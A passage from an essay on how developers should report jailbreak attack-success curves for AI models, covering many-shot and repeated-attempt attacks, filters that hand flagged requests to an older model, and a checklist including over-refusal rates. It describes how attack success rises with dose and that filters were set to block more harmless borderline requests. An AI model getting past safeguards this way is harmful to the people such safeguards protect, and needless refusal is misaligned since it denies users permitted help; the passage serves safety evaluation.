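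For commercial products, the model's own curve may describe behavior that users never encounter. When filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, often answers instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% attack success rate reported for Fable 5.1 is therefore almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8. The 369 direct responses don't prove that Fable 5.1 is much safer, since the filters may have let through only the weaker attacks.

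That is a good reason to publish two curves, one for the model alone and one for the complete product. The model's curve matters if a filter fails or someone steals the weights, and it is the only relevant one for an open-weight model that people run without filters. It is also the one to use for studying safety training. The product's curve is a better guide to what an ordinary attacker can do. Anthropic already reports many results with and without particular safeguards, so publishing both curves would be a modest extension.

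Publishing a test gives developers a target to train on. Meta reported that its training largely neutralised attacks of up to 256 shots on Llama 3, and Kim and colleagues saw the jump to 85% at 512 shots. A published test that stopped at 256 would have missed that jump. Evaluators can make training to the test harder by keeping some requests private and choosing a few doses at random for each new model.

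Publishing a curve might also help attackers by showing them how much context to use. This risk is real when the curve rises suddenly at a particular dose in a deployed model, and per-request results could reveal which dangerous topics the model handles worst. But anyone with access to the model can find an effective dose by trying several, at roughly the price calculated above. Developers could give the full data to a government institute first and publish it once they have fixed the problem. They could also replace the requests with anonymous labels and broad categories, which would preserve nearly everything a statistician needs.

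### A minimum report

Readers can't check a curve from a smooth line on a chart. Outside groups already assess how verifiable system cards are. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the verifiability of cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A report that such a group could check would contain at least the following for each family of attacks.

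- The unit of dose and the full range tested, including zero and the longest context that the product accepts. For many-shot attacks, this means giving both shots and tokens, the mix of harmful and harmless examples, and whether longer prompts extend the shorter ones. For repeated attempts, it means saying whether the attacker stops after a success.
- The number of successes and the number of trials at every dose, with a 95% interval. "0 of 50" is more informative than "0%". The intervals should allow for several responses to the same request.
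- Results for each request at each dose, under anonymous labels, with at least five responses per request at some of the doses. A few hundred requests would be a reasonable minimum for claims about shape.
- A comparison of the judge with human labels at low, middle and high doses, with incoherent responses in their own category.
- Performance on harmless tasks after the same adversarial context, to reveal any general loss of ability.
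- The over-refusal rate after the same context, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless single requests when it ran without a system prompt, but that is a result at zero dose. The complete product needs this curve as well, since filters can block harmless requests too. Anthropic deliberately set the filters on Fable 5 to block more borderline requests than those on earlier models, accepting more false positives in return.
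- At least two competing formulas, which the evaluator fits without the highest doses and then uses to predict them. A power law or a sigmoid should have to beat a simple forecast that success will stay where it was at the last fitted dose. If neither does, the report should give the measured points and no slope.
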